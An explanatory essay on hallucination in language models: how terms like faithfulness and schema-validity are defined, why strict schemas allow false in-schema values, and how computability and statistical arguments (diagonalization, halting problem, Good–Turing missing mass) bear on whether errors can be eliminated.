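# Can hallucinations in language models be eliminated, and why do strict schemas not guarantee faithful output?

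## What counts as a hallucination, and what does a schema ask of a model?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they write is false or has no basis in the document a user gave them. Researchers call this hallucination, and several papers argue that it can never be fully prevented. Developers who need dependable output often give the model a schema, a fixed list of the fields, types or labels it may use. Even so, models have produced items that were not on the list, and output that keeps to the list can still be false. How serious these problems are depends a good deal on how the central terms are defined, and researchers use those terms loosely.

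### How a model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A typical vocabulary has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026). Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws a token at random according to those probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process until it draws a special token that marks the end.

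Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, shows how a model chooses the next word, using a toy vocabulary of three words. The prompt is "The dog chased", and the scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". To turn scores into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so "cat" gets e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.0 + e^0.1), or 0.659. "Ball" gets 0.242 and "car" gets 0.099, so the model picks "car" about one time in ten. Before this conversion, the scores are divided by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, "cat" has a probability of about 0.86, and at 2 it has about 0.50.

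Nothing in this loop looks up a fact. During training, the model processes trillions of tokens of text, and its internal numbers are adjusted to make the token that actually came next more probable. The result, as Barolo stresses, is a distribution over text rather than a store of facts. A false continuation can have a high probability, and in that case lowering the temperature only makes the model produce the falsehood more consistently. Many products now add a search tool, but the search results are added to the text from which the model computes its next token. The loop also never deletes anything. The model may correct a mistake later, but until it does, every new token builds on that mistake, and Krishnamurthy describes how the text can drift into coherent but unsupported passages.

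### False, unsupported, or both

This report uses "hallucination" broadly, to mean a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported by the source the model received. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots, without giving them a source, what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said that it didn't know.

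The "either/or" in the definition covers two properties. Factuality is agreement with the world, and faithfulness is agreement with the source text or data that the model received. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, sorts hallucinations into failures of one or the other, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives an example of each. "Charles Lindbergh was the first to walk on the moon" is a failure of factuality. A summary that says the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article says the regulator approved it in 2019, is a failure of faithfulness. That summary is also false, as most unfaithful statements are, which is probably why people confuse the two properties. But a faithful summary can also be false, because it will repeat any mistake in the article.

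An older distinction concerns where the bad content comes from. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had annotators compare one-sentence summaries with the BBC articles behind them. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the source. For example, one system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", but the article mentions Khan only as the Labour candidate in an election not yet held. An extrinsic hallucination adds something the source does not contain. Another system's summary of the same article dated the election to 2016, although the article never gives the year.

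The year was right and also appeared in the journalist's own summary, but Maynez and colleagues still count it as a hallucination because the article does not support it. They call it a factual hallucination and would accept such additions where they improve the summary, though they admit that the field has no consensus on this. The question made little practical difference in their sample, where more than 70% of the summaries contained a hallucination, most of these were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong. But those systems date from 2020, and a model with better background knowledge will presumably make more true additions.

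### Why the definitions disagree

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that contains "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", followed by the question of where Holmes lives. The model answers that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who works on summarization would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while someone who works on general question answering would call it correct.

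Liu and colleagues trace the term "hallucination" to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gave a much-cited definition that still referred to a source, "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Then people began asking models questions without supplying a source, and the term came to cover any factual error as well.

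In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) want to reverse that spread. They define a hallucination as output inconsistent with the prompt or the training data, and they redefine "extrinsic" hallucination as inconsistency with the training data. They treat factual error as a separate problem. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 says, in late 2024, that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. The answer is wrong, because Paris had since hosted the games, but on this view it is not a hallucination, because it is consistent with the training data. If a document in the prompt places the 2024 games on Mars, and the model is asked where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination even though the games were held there.

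This definition is coherent, and Bang and colleagues have a practical motive for it, since a model can avoid their kind of hallucination by declining to answer, without any new knowledge. But most companies do not publish their training data, so an outsider usually cannot check whether an answer agrees with it. *HalluLens* gets around this by assuming that the models trained on Wikipedia and by asking about things that do not exist.

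Liu and colleagues propose that evaluators state their reference instead of arguing about the word "hallucination". The reference specifies what counts as true for the task, which part of that the model can access, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output then hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false by that reference. A drawback is that a claim of unknown status does not count as a hallucination, whereas Maynez and colleagues would count it if the source did not support it.

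Others object to the word itself. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) discusses the objection that a hallucinating person misperceives something, while a model is indifferent to truth. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched fourteen databases for definitions and found no consistent use, but the term remains in use. Kalai and colleagues avoid the dispute by assuming that every plausible output is already classified as either valid or an error, and then asking how often a model produces errors.

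### What a schema is

A schema specifies the fields, types, labels or relations that an output may contain. The most common kind for language models applies to JSON, a plain-text format that stores data as named fields with values, such as a field "total" with the value 120. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft internet standard, defines a schema as a list of rules that classify any JSON document as inside or outside a set. A rule might require a field to be present or to hold a number. According to JSON Schema's *Enumerated and constant values*, the "enum" keyword restricts a field to a list of accepted values.

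The draft standard also requires the checking software to accept or reject a document based only on the document and the schema. "Schema-valid" therefore means that an output satisfies every rule in the schema, whether or not its content is true.

Databases have had schemas for much longer, as lists of columns, each with a type and sometimes a set of permitted values. *Specify Allowed Field Values*, a page in the manual for MongoDB, which stores records as JSON-like documents, gives the example of a clothing company that ships only to France, the United Kingdom and the United States. The database can reject a record that lists any other country. The manual recommends this as a guard against typing errors, and it is a good one, but the database will still accept the record if a clerk enters the United States for a French customer.

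An ontology does a similar job for knowledge. It lists the kinds of thing in a domain and the relations that can hold between them, with a fixed name for each relation and limits on what it may connect. *Text2KGBench* (Mihindukulasooriya, Tiwari and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model given an ontology and a sentence can extract facts such as director("Lion King", "Roger Allers"). It scores conformance to the ontology separately from accuracy, because an output can conform without being accurate. The sentence behind that example also names Don Hahn, as producer. The output director("Lion King", "Don Hahn") would be false, even though it uses a permitted relation and two names from the sentence.

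### Three ways of using a schema

A developer can simply describe the schema in the prompt. The description makes compliant output more probable, often much more, but it blocks nothing.

Another option is to check the output after generation with ordinary software. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) combines this with a description in the prompt. The Python library Pydantic tests the output, and a failure triggers up to three further attempts, each with the error message added. Pydantic ran in its default mode, which ignores extra fields, so a field that the model had invented would not have counted as a failure. The checker in *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (2026) tests clinical output for code formats, numeric ranges and safety flags as well as fields and types, and the study proposes human review for output that still fails after three rounds.

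Finally, the provider can enforce the schema during generation through constrained decoding, which blocks, at each step, every token that could not lead to schema-valid output. *ExtractBench* (2026) describes how providers build this into their services. The setting that turns it on is often called "strict mode". It is easy to confuse with the weaker "JSON mode", which ensures only that the output is valid JSON, according to OpenAI's documentation.

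### An invoice with no right answer

Suppose a firm uses a model to enter invoices into its accounts. One invoice is marked "paid by bank transfer", but the schema's payment method field allows only card, cash or cheque.

The answer "bank transfer" is faithful to the invoice, but the schema does not contain it, which makes it an out-of-schema item. The answer "card" is schema-valid but false. This is an in-schema error, a value that the schema allows but the source contradicts or does not support. No answer is both faithful and schema-valid, and whoever wrote the list of allowed values is at fault.

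If the schema is only in the prompt, the model may give either answer. A check after generation will reject "bank transfer" and accept "card", so a retry can replace a true answer with a false one. Enforcement during generation rules out "bank transfer" from the start and leaves the model three wrong values to choose from. The schema's author could let the model leave the field empty by allowing the value null, and OpenAI's documentation shows how. The same documentation warns that a model will try to fit the schema even when the input is unrelated to it, which can result in hallucinations.

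Yet it also promises that with enforcement a developer need not worry about the model "hallucinating an invalid enum value". In that sense, "bank transfer" is the hallucination. *Text2KGBench* similarly scores any relation missing from the ontology as a "relation hallucination", even where the sentence supports it. By the broad definition above, the hallucination is "card", not "bank transfer". So "schemas stop hallucination" can fairly describe a product in the first sense and still mislead the firm's accountant.

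### Four meanings of "eliminate"

"Eliminate" is no clearer, and whether hallucinations can be eliminated depends on which of four things a person means by it.

The most demanding standard is **no error on any possible input**. Cossio gives a formal version from the paper *Hallucination is Inevitable*. Let f(s) be the one correct output for a string s, and let h_i be the model after i rounds of training. The model hallucinates if, for every i, there is at least one string s, possibly a different one each time, for which h_i(s) ≠ f(s). Success would require a correct output for every finite string, including invoices that nobody will send.

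A firm is more likely to want **no error on the inputs that occur**. Krishnamurthy defines a hallucination rate that fits this reading:

Hall = E_{x∼D} E_{y∼π(·|x)} [1 − V(c(y))]

Here D is the distribution of prompts that users send, and π(·|x) is the model's distribution over outputs y for a prompt x. The claim in the output is c(y), and V scores it from 0 for a clear falsehood to 1 for full support. The formula averages over prompts and over the model's random draws. Elimination means the result is exactly zero. Prompts that users never send have no weight in the average, so a model could fail on some bizarre string and still make no errors on the prompts the firm receives. A proof that such a string always exists therefore does not settle the firm's question.

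Another possible meaning is **an error rate below any chosen level**. For any ceiling someone names, whether one wrong field in ten thousand or one in a million, there is a system that stays under it. Many buyers would call this elimination, but a mathematician would not, because the rate never has to reach zero.

The last is **no error among the questions answered**. It permits abstention, which means declining to answer, for example with "I don't know" or an empty field. The invoice reader may leave the payment method blank any number of times, provided that every value it does fill in is right. This standard is far too easy to meet on its own because, as Kalai and colleagues note, a model that responds to everything with "I don't know" never generates a falsehood. Anyone who claims a model meets it therefore also needs to report the share of questions the model answered.

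## Does computability theory prove that every model must hallucinate?

Computability theory is the study of what computer programs can and cannot work out, even with unlimited time and memory. Its founders showed in the 1930s that for some questions no program gives the right answer every time. A language model is a program, so several researchers have used results of this kind to argue that every model must hallucinate. The best-known argument is in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024). Its theorems are correct, but they prove much less than the title suggests. An older argument from the same theory is stronger, though its conclusion can also be avoided.

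### The diagonal proof

Xu and colleagues replace the real world with a much simpler one, which they call a formal world. It consists of every finite string of tokens, each paired with its one correct output by a function f. For example, f might pair "Is shark a fish or mammal?" with "Fish." In this setting, a model is any program that accepts every string and always stops with an output. The proof does not depend on the model's architecture or size.

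Training shows the model samples of f one at a time, with no limit on their number. Under the definition quoted earlier, the model hallucinates if every state it passes through gets at least one string wrong. It can therefore make any finite number of mistakes while it learns without meeting that definition, provided it eventually reaches a state that makes none.

The proof uses diagonalization, a method that Georg Cantor invented in the nineteenth century to show that no list can contain all the real numbers. Suppose a program can list the models in question one after another. (This holds for all existing models, according to Xu and colleagues, because they all run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.) Write the models down the side of a table and the strings along the top, and enter each model's output. Here is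 the corner of such a table, with three invented models and three strings:

| | s_0: Is a shark a fish? | s_1: Is 7 a prime number? | s_2: Is Paris in France? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model h_0 | **yes** | yes | yes |
| Model h_1 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model h_2 | no | yes | **yes** |
| Truth function f | no | no | no |

The last row comes from the diagonal, in bold, by the rule

f(s_i) = Δ(h_i(s_i))

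where h_i is now the model in row i, and Δ is any computable rule that always changes the string it receives. In this table Δ turns "yes" into "no" and everything else into "yes". Model h_0 says "yes" to the first string, so f makes the correct output "no". In the same way f contradicts h_1 on the second string and h_2 on the third. Further down an infinite table, model 5,000 fails on string 5,000. No model on the list agrees with f everywhere.

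In the full proof, each row holds one state of a model. Row 0 is the first model before training, row 1 is the second model before training, row 2 is the first model after one sample, and a formula gives every other combination of model and sample count its own row. A program can compute f one string at a time, even though f depends on the trained models and their training samples come from f. This isn't circular because the state in row k has been trained on at most k samples, all for strings earlier than s_k.

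One error per model might not matter much. To get infinitely many, Xu and colleagues make f(s_i) differ from the outputs of all the models from h_0 to h_i. In the table, f still gives "no" for the first two strings. For the third, the models' outputs include both "yes" and "no", so f needs a different answer, such as "Tuesday". Each model h_k is then wrong on every string from s_k onwards, which means h_0 is wrong on all of them.

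Because a list can contain just one model, the result applies to any single model, so some truth function exists on which that model errs infinitely often. Xu and colleagues add the corollary that no model can prevent itself from hallucinating. A model that could do so would have an error-free state for every truth function f, which the theorem rules out. They conclude that chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, cannot eliminate hallucination. A group of models working together cannot eliminate it either, because the group is itself one program.

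### A truth function built to disagree

Model h_0 answered all three questions correctly: sharks are fish, 7 is prime and Paris is in France. The construction makes h_0 wrong anyway, because f depends only on what the models output. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which restates the theorem, points out that the proof needs a truth function defined outside the set of models, but nothing in the proof ties that function to the facts.

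The theorem about single models is that for every model there is some f that it gets wrong. "Hallucination is inevitable" suggests that every model gets one particular f wrong, the truth about our world. That can't happen if f is computable, because a program that computes f would be a model with no errors. The f in the table is computable, since anyone can run the models and change their outputs. A perfect program for it therefore exists but isn't on the list, and adding it to the list would produce a different f.

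Xu and colleagues write that the formal world is part of the real world, and conclude that hallucination is inevitable in the real world too. But a formal world in which the answer to "Is Paris in France?" is "no" contradicts the real world, so it cannot be part of it. To complete the argument, they would have to show that the actual truth is one of the functions on which a given model must hallucinate, and the theorem does not show this.

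On a more charitable reading, the function f is a legitimate mathematical object, so a user could type out its definition and ask for its value at s_2, and that question has a true answer in our world. But the prompt is then a new string, and the proof doesn't establish how a model would reply to it. The diagonal argument does apply to a few real prompts, those that refer to the model's own reply. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a model for a grammatical sentence that it cannot generate, so no reply can be right. Still, few people would call a failure on that request a hallucination, and practical tasks such as processing invoices don't depend on it.

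An appendix to *Hallucination is Inevitable* contains a theorem in the other direction. For any collection of truth functions that a program can list, there is a learner that makes no errors after finitely many samples, whichever function in the collection is the true one. The classic learner of this kind goes down the list and uses the first function that fits every sample so far, and it eventually settles on one that is right everywhere. Whether a model can be perfect in this framework thus depends on whether the truth belongs to a collection that the developer could specify in advance. The function that returns the nth character of a string plainly does, but nobody knows whether the same holds for everything people ask chatbots.

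Xu and colleagues also describe tasks that have a fixed, ordinary truth function but take too long for a polynomial-time program to complete. One is to list every string of n letters that uses only "a" and "b". The list has 2^n entries, so the time needed to write it grows exponentially with n. This is a better argument than the diagonal one because the correct answer does not depend on any model's output. But it shows only that a program would run out of time on a very long list, which is not what people usually mean by hallucination.

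Five models attempted the task between December 2023 and May 2024. The two versions of GPT-4 succeeded up to n = 6 and failed at n = 7, where the correct answer has 128 strings and 896 characters. That is well within the length those models could handle, and a two-line program produces it instantly, so the exponential growth does not explain the failure at n = 7.

### "I don't know" and outside help

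The formal world has one correct output per string. If that output is "Fish.", then "Mammal." and "I don't know" are both hallucinations. This definition conflicts with ordinary usage, and Xu and colleagues do not apply it consistently. They write in their discussion that a model that never answers will never hallucinate, and that a useful model may decline any number of questions before it answers one.

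One of their experiments also follows the lenient rule. They invented an ordering of strings, showed the models some examples, and asked about strings missing from the examples. A model that replied "unknown" to every such question would have passed, but none of the models passed. They tended to be inconsistent, for example replying "unknown" when asked whether x comes before y and "true" when asked whether y comes before x.

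The theorem is much weaker if models may abstain. Xu and colleagues still claim that a model that answers some unseen question will hallucinate "in some formal world". That is true, but it is true of any answer anyone gives. For example, a teacher who says that Paris is in France is also wrong in some formal world.

Their second exception is for models with access to outside knowledge. A model that consults a database or search engine gets information about f from outside its training samples, and they state that the theorem about single models is then "inapplicable". They leave open whether this works at scale.

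The exception for outside help holds only if the source reflects the truth function f, whatever f turns out to be. A model together with a fixed database is still a program, so the diagonal construction will produce an f on which the pair hallucinates. People normally build sources to meet this condition. A shop's price list, for example, contains the shop's actual prices, and someone updates the list when the prices change.

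Given both exceptions, the remaining claim is the one in the paper's discussion section that models trained only on input-output pairs will hallucinate when used as "general problem solvers". "General" has to mean correct for every possible computable truth function, a standard no person or program has ever met.

### Questions that no program can always answer

A stronger argument replaces the diagonal table with a real question, whether one statement in first-order logic entails another. Xu and colleagues include this in their list of difficult tasks but do little with it. First-order logic is a formal language for statements about individuals, with words such as "every" and "some". One statement entails another if every situation that makes the first true also makes the second true. For example, "Every dog barks, and Rex is a dog" entails "Rex barks". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved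 in the 1930s that no program can answer this question correctly for every pair of statements.

This truth function is the same for every language model. It was fixed long before any existed, and nobody designed it to make them fail. It is also not computable, so no program outside the list gives the right answer on every input either.

Because a perfect program is impossible, any program that always answers is wrong infinitely often. Wang and colleagues give the argument for a related task, the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a model made only finitely many errors on this task. Then a program that took the right answers for those cases from a lookup table, and used the model for everything else, would always be correct. Turing proved that no such program exists, so the model must make infinitely many errors.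 The argument works even if nobody knows the table's entries, because it only requires that such a table could exist.

The argument also covers models that choose their words at random. Wang and colleagues take whichever of the two answers has a probability above one half. If that were the right answer in all but finitely many cases, the same patched program would solve the halting problem. So for infinitely many programs, the model gives the right answer no more than half the time.

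All this assumes that the program must answer. If it may abstain, it can avoid error completely, even on first-order entailment. Whenever one statement entails another, a finite proof exists, so the program can spend, say, an hour looking for one and answer "yes" if it succeeds. It can also look for a small situation in which the first statement is true and the second false, and answer "no" if it finds one. If both searches fail, it answers "I don't know". The program will still abstain on infinitely many questions, because otherwise another lookup table could supply the missing answers and turn it into the program that Church and Turing ruled out.

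Some statements of arithmetic are provable from the usual axioms, some are refutable, and some are neither. No program that always stops can answer correctly in the first two cases and abstain, by saying "I don't know", only in the third. Logicians express this result by calling the provable and the refutable statements computably inseparable.

*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) describes the choice between abstaining and guaranteeing answers on a large domain as a problem of this kind. It credits the impossibility result for forced answers to Church and Turing and presents no new theorem about computability. I think this is the right way to describe the theory's contribution.

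 What a builder can take from it is a choice between answering everything and never being wrong.

How much this matters depends on what people ask. Someone who wants a model to verify software or check proofs will run into undecidable problems, but the firm with the invoices will not, because reading a payment method off a page is a computable task. Even for undecidable problems, the theorems concern inputs of unlimited length. Any real model has a maximum prompt length, so the number of different prompts it can receive is enormous but finite, and a correct lookup table for a finite set of questions always exists in principle.

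### Gödel and the halting problem

In *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) argue more broadly that every stage of a model's work, from its training data to the checking of its output, has a probability of hallucination that no improvement can reduce to zero.

Their first argument draws on Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They imagine a model that outputs the statement that there are facts beyond those in its training data, and they conclude that the model has hallucinated whether the statement is true or false. If it is false, the model has output a falsehood. If it is true, nothing in the training data can verify it, and Banerjee and colleagues count unverifiable output as a form of hallucination.

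The sentence is true, because no dataset contains every fact, and most people would call it correct and modest. The argument also assumes that the model produces the sentence, which it need not do. Incomplete training data is a real problem, but it doesn't force a model to make up what is missing.

Their other arguments rest on the halting problem. No program can determine for every program whether it will stop, so they argue that a model cannot know where its own output will end, and therefore cannot know what it will generate. They conclude that it may generate anything, including falsehoods. This argument requires language models to be able to imitate any other program, which they support by citing a result about models with added memory. But an ordinary model with a limit on the length of its text has only finitely many possible states, and an operator can stop it after a set number of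 tokens. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, assume that models always stop. Even if a model could run forever, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because a model can generate true text without knowing in advance what it will generate.

Their argument about retrieval has a similar gap. They argue that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will pick out the right fact. Even if this is true, it doesn't follow that every program picks out wrong facts. A program that looks up a name in a phone book and prints the number next to it does so correctly every time, even if no general procedure can check every program.

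The argument about fact-checking is weaker still. Banerjee and colleagues take an ideal model to be a program that gives the perfect response to any prompt, and they claim that no checker can turn another model's outputs into the ideal model's in a finite number of steps. But their checker has access to the ideal model, so it could run that model and return the result.

We can expect a nonzero error rate for a simpler reason that doesn't depend on Gödel's or Turing's results. The conversion of scores into probabilities described earlier gives every token a probability above zero, so a model that draws from the full distribution can produce any string, including false ones. Developers can remove this source of error by discarding improbable tokens or always taking the most probable one, but the model will still be wrong wherever its most probable answer is wrong.

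### An auction of ideas

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, asks a different question, which is whether a model can combine its internal knowledge into a perfect answer. The paper treats the model's internal components as bidders in an auction, each holding part of the knowledge and competing to influence the answer. For the answer to be perfect, the components must report what they know truthfully, the answer must contain no more confidence than they supplied, every relevant component must contribute, and the result must be the best that the available knowledge allows. Karpowicz proves that no way of combining the components can meet all four conditions when the components compete over a fact they hold in common.

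The first version of the proof uses the Green–Laffont theorem from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to set rules for self-interested participants. Roughly, rules that make everyone report truthfully and select the best outcome cannot in general make the payments balance. In the second version, the components report probabilities, and balance fails whenever they assign different probabilities to the token that actually occurred. The third version treats the model's scores as a sum of contributions from separate channels, and the imbalance is always present.

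Karpowicz states in the current version of the paper that the result does not prove that every model or every query must fail, and that an answer with excess confidence may be true. In the third setting, dividing the model into channels differently changes the size of the imbalance but not the output, so that size cannot measure whether the output is false.

The paper's own example shows that its subject is far from hallucination in the usual sense. A user asks about the outcome of talks between two countries, and the model has information that they were negotiating a trade agreement but not about how the talks ended. A reply saying just that would be true and would use all the information the model has. Karpowicz objects only that users may find it unsatisfying. So even where the theorem's conditions hold and rule out an ideal answer, the model can still give an honest one.

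### The oracle escape

Wang and colleagues combine several of these ideas into a hierarchy of three limits. The first is the diagonal argument, adapted to models that choose their outputs at random. For each model, they pick one input and declare the model's most probable output incorrect, so its probability of error on that input is at least one divided by the number of possible outputs. For replies of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, that minimum is about 1 in 10^470. The second limit is the halting problem.

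The third limit is storage. A model of finite size cannot reproduce a random string that contains more information than the model can hold. The paper's everyday example is reciting a particular paragraph of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* word for word. This limit matters most in practice of the three, because a model has to compress its training data and will lose details. But it only limits what the model can recite, and a model that lacks the paragraph could say so unless it has to answer.

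Wang and colleagues then describe what they call an absolute escape, which uses an oracle. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that returns the correct answer to a question in one step, even if no program could compute it. They let an oracle define the truth, and prove that a model never hallucinates if it passes each question to the oracle and copies the reply. They present this as a formal explanation of why retrieval (supplying a model with documents from an outside source) helps.

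The proof is valid but establishes very little, because it assumes a source that is right about everything and a model that always consults it and copies its reply unaltered. Any real retrieval system can fail on all of these points. In the paper's experiment, Mistral-7B, a small model, answered questions about invented scientific facts from a searchable collection. Its accuracy was about 98.6%, which is high but still leaves some errors. With 15% of the data corrupted, accuracy was 76.5%.

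Banerjee and colleagues claim that their results extend even to machines with oracles, which appears to contradict the other paper. Correct mathematics supports both papers on this point. An oracle for the halting problem can determine whether any ordinary program halts, but no program with that oracle can determine this for all programs with the same oracle. So an oracle removes every error on the questions it covers, but there are always harder questions it doesn't cover.

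### Infinitely many errors can be very rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) give the most direct reply to the diagonal argument in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept the argument in full and strengthen it by constructing a single truth function on which every possible program errs infinitely often. (This function cannot be computable, for the reason given above.) They also allow a question to have several acceptable answers. Then they ask how probable the errors are.

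An infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users send string s_0 with probability 1/2, s_1 with probability 1/4, s_2 with probability 1/8, and so on. A model that is right on the first twenty strings and wrong on all the rest makes infinitely many errors, but a user would see one only about once in a million prompts. If the model is right on the first forty, the error rate falls to about one in a trillion. In terms of the four meanings of "eliminate", the error rate can be brought below any chosen level here, even though zero errors on all inputs is impossible.

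Suzuki and colleagues prove that, for any truth function and any distribution of prompts, there is a training method that brings the probability of hallucination below any chosen level, with any chosen degree of certainty, given enough data. Their proof uses a program they call the Rote Memorizer. It stores every question and answer from the training data, returns the stored answer when a question comes up again, and returns an empty string otherwise. With enough data, it will have seen nearly every question that users send.

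The conditions are demanding. The training questions must come from the same distribution as users' questions, and the training answers must all be acceptable. It would be enough, though, for the most frequent answer to each question to be acceptable. The truth must not change over time. To know in advance how much data is enough, the developer also needs some information about how long the prompts will be.

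Above all, the Rote Memorizer needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with the length of the prompts, because it learns nothing about one question from another. There are more than 10^28 strings of 20 characters made from the letters of the alphabet and a space, while models train on trillions of tokens. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that without further assumptions about the truth, every method needs an exponential amount of data in the worst case. They regard this as a reason to study the structure of real language, which is far from the worst case. For example, someone who has learned to add can work out a sum without having memorized it.

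They conclude that when hallucination is a practical problem, the cause lies in the data or the algorithm, and that the diagonal argument cannot explain it. That seems right, but it doesn't mean the problem can be fixed, because a shortage of data can be permanent. Whether a very small probability of error is acceptable depends on the use. They compare it with data compression, where engineers routinely accept a negligible risk of losing information, but concede that other fields may see it differently.

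The diagonal argument also explains little about the errors people encounter. In the 2024 Scientific American article *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, said that the proof by Xu and colleagues appears to be accurate but is too broad to explain why specific errors happen. He added that models also hallucinate on simple requests, so the problem is more widespread than the proof shows.

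Xu and colleagues acknowledge this gap, listing among their work's limitations that it does not account for hallucinations on problems within a model's abilities. The three chatbots that invented meanings for "PGGB" did not face an undecidable problem. The correct answer was a short phrase that any of them could have stored, and they could also have said "I don't know". A separate line of research uses statistics instead of computability to try to explain why models get such questions wrong.

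## Why does training on accurate text still produce false statements?

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, under certain assumptions, a model will produce falsehoods even if every sentence in its training data is true. The statistical explanation is, roughly, that training rewards a model for predicting text, and good predictions require it to assign some probability to facts that were not in its training data.

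"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" gives the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. People often write sentences like this, so a phone keyboard that predicts text should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But if a model makes up a new sentence of this kind, it will almost certainly be false, because the lunches people actually ate are a tiny fraction of the lunches one could describe.

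Kalai and Vempala call a fact arbitrary when nobody can work it out from other facts. They see no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, because it can learn rules such as the one that makes 572 smaller than 120,523.

### Counting the birthdays a model has not seen

Suppose the training data contains ten sentences that give someone's birthday. Four give Albert Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other three each give a different private person's. How likely is an eleventh sentence from the same sources to give the birthday of someone not mentioned in the first ten?

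The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, is the fraction of examples that occur exactly once. Here that is three out of ten, or 30%. The estimate makes sense because this is also the fraction of sentences that give a birthday found in none of the other nine. If we remove any one sentence about Einstein or Curie, the same birthday still appears in another, but if we remove a private person's sentence, that birthday is gone.

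The method estimates the missing mass, the probability that the next example contains a fact absent from the training data. Ten examples are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the typical error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. The method works even when the total number of people is unknown.

The explanation also depends on calibration, which means that the probabilities a model assigns match how often the events occur. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. Kalai and Vempala apply this to whole statements. Birthdays outside the training data make up about 30% of the birthday sentences people write, so a calibrated model has to give unseen birthdays a total probability of about 30% or more. But the model has no information about which of them are true, and each person has 364 wrong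 dates and one right one (ignoring leap years), so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

Kalai and Vempala show that a model's hallucination rate is at least the fraction of facts seen exactly once in training, minus the model's miscalibration and some terms that are usually small. They assume that falsehoods greatly outnumber truths and that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. They also show that the bound still holds if the likelihoods differ somewhat.

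### From writing to judging

That version includes neither prompts nor the option to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues add both in the paper with the PGGB example, and derive the result from the more familiar problem of sorting items into two classes.

Imagine a test in which a program sees one plausible output at a time and labels it "valid" or "error". Half of the test items are valid outputs, drawn from the same distribution as the training data. The other half are errors, drawn uniformly at random from all the plausible errors. Any language model can take this test because it assigns a probability to every output. The label is "valid" if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and "error" if it is not. Kalai and colleagues prove that

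err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

On the left, err is the probability that the model generates an error. On the right, err_iiv is the share of the test that it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |V| is the number of valid outputs and |E| the number of erroneous ones, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model generates outputs to which it gives a probability above 1/|E| and how often those outputs occur in real text.

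The proof treats the two kinds of test mistake separately. The first is a false statement that the model labels "valid". Each such statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model gives it a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, so the model generates it more than twice as often as it appears in the test. Together, these statements therefore add at least twice their share of the test to err.

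The other mistakes are valid statements that the model labels "error" because they fall below the threshold. Half of the test items are valid, so the share of real text below the threshold is twice the share of test items that are mistakes of this kind. The model's own output falls below the threshold equally often, to within δ. Very little of that output can be valid, at most |V|/|E|, because there are at most |V| valid statements and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the output below the threshold must be errors, and adding the results for the two kinds of mistake gives the inequality.

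Some models never err, and the inequality must hold for them too. If 10% of the training text consists of "I don't know", a model that always gives that answer has a δ of 0.9, which is enough to bring the bound down to zero. A model that only recites its training data also never errs. Its δ and 2·err_iiv both equal the missing mass, so they cancel, as long as the possible errors outnumber the training examples.

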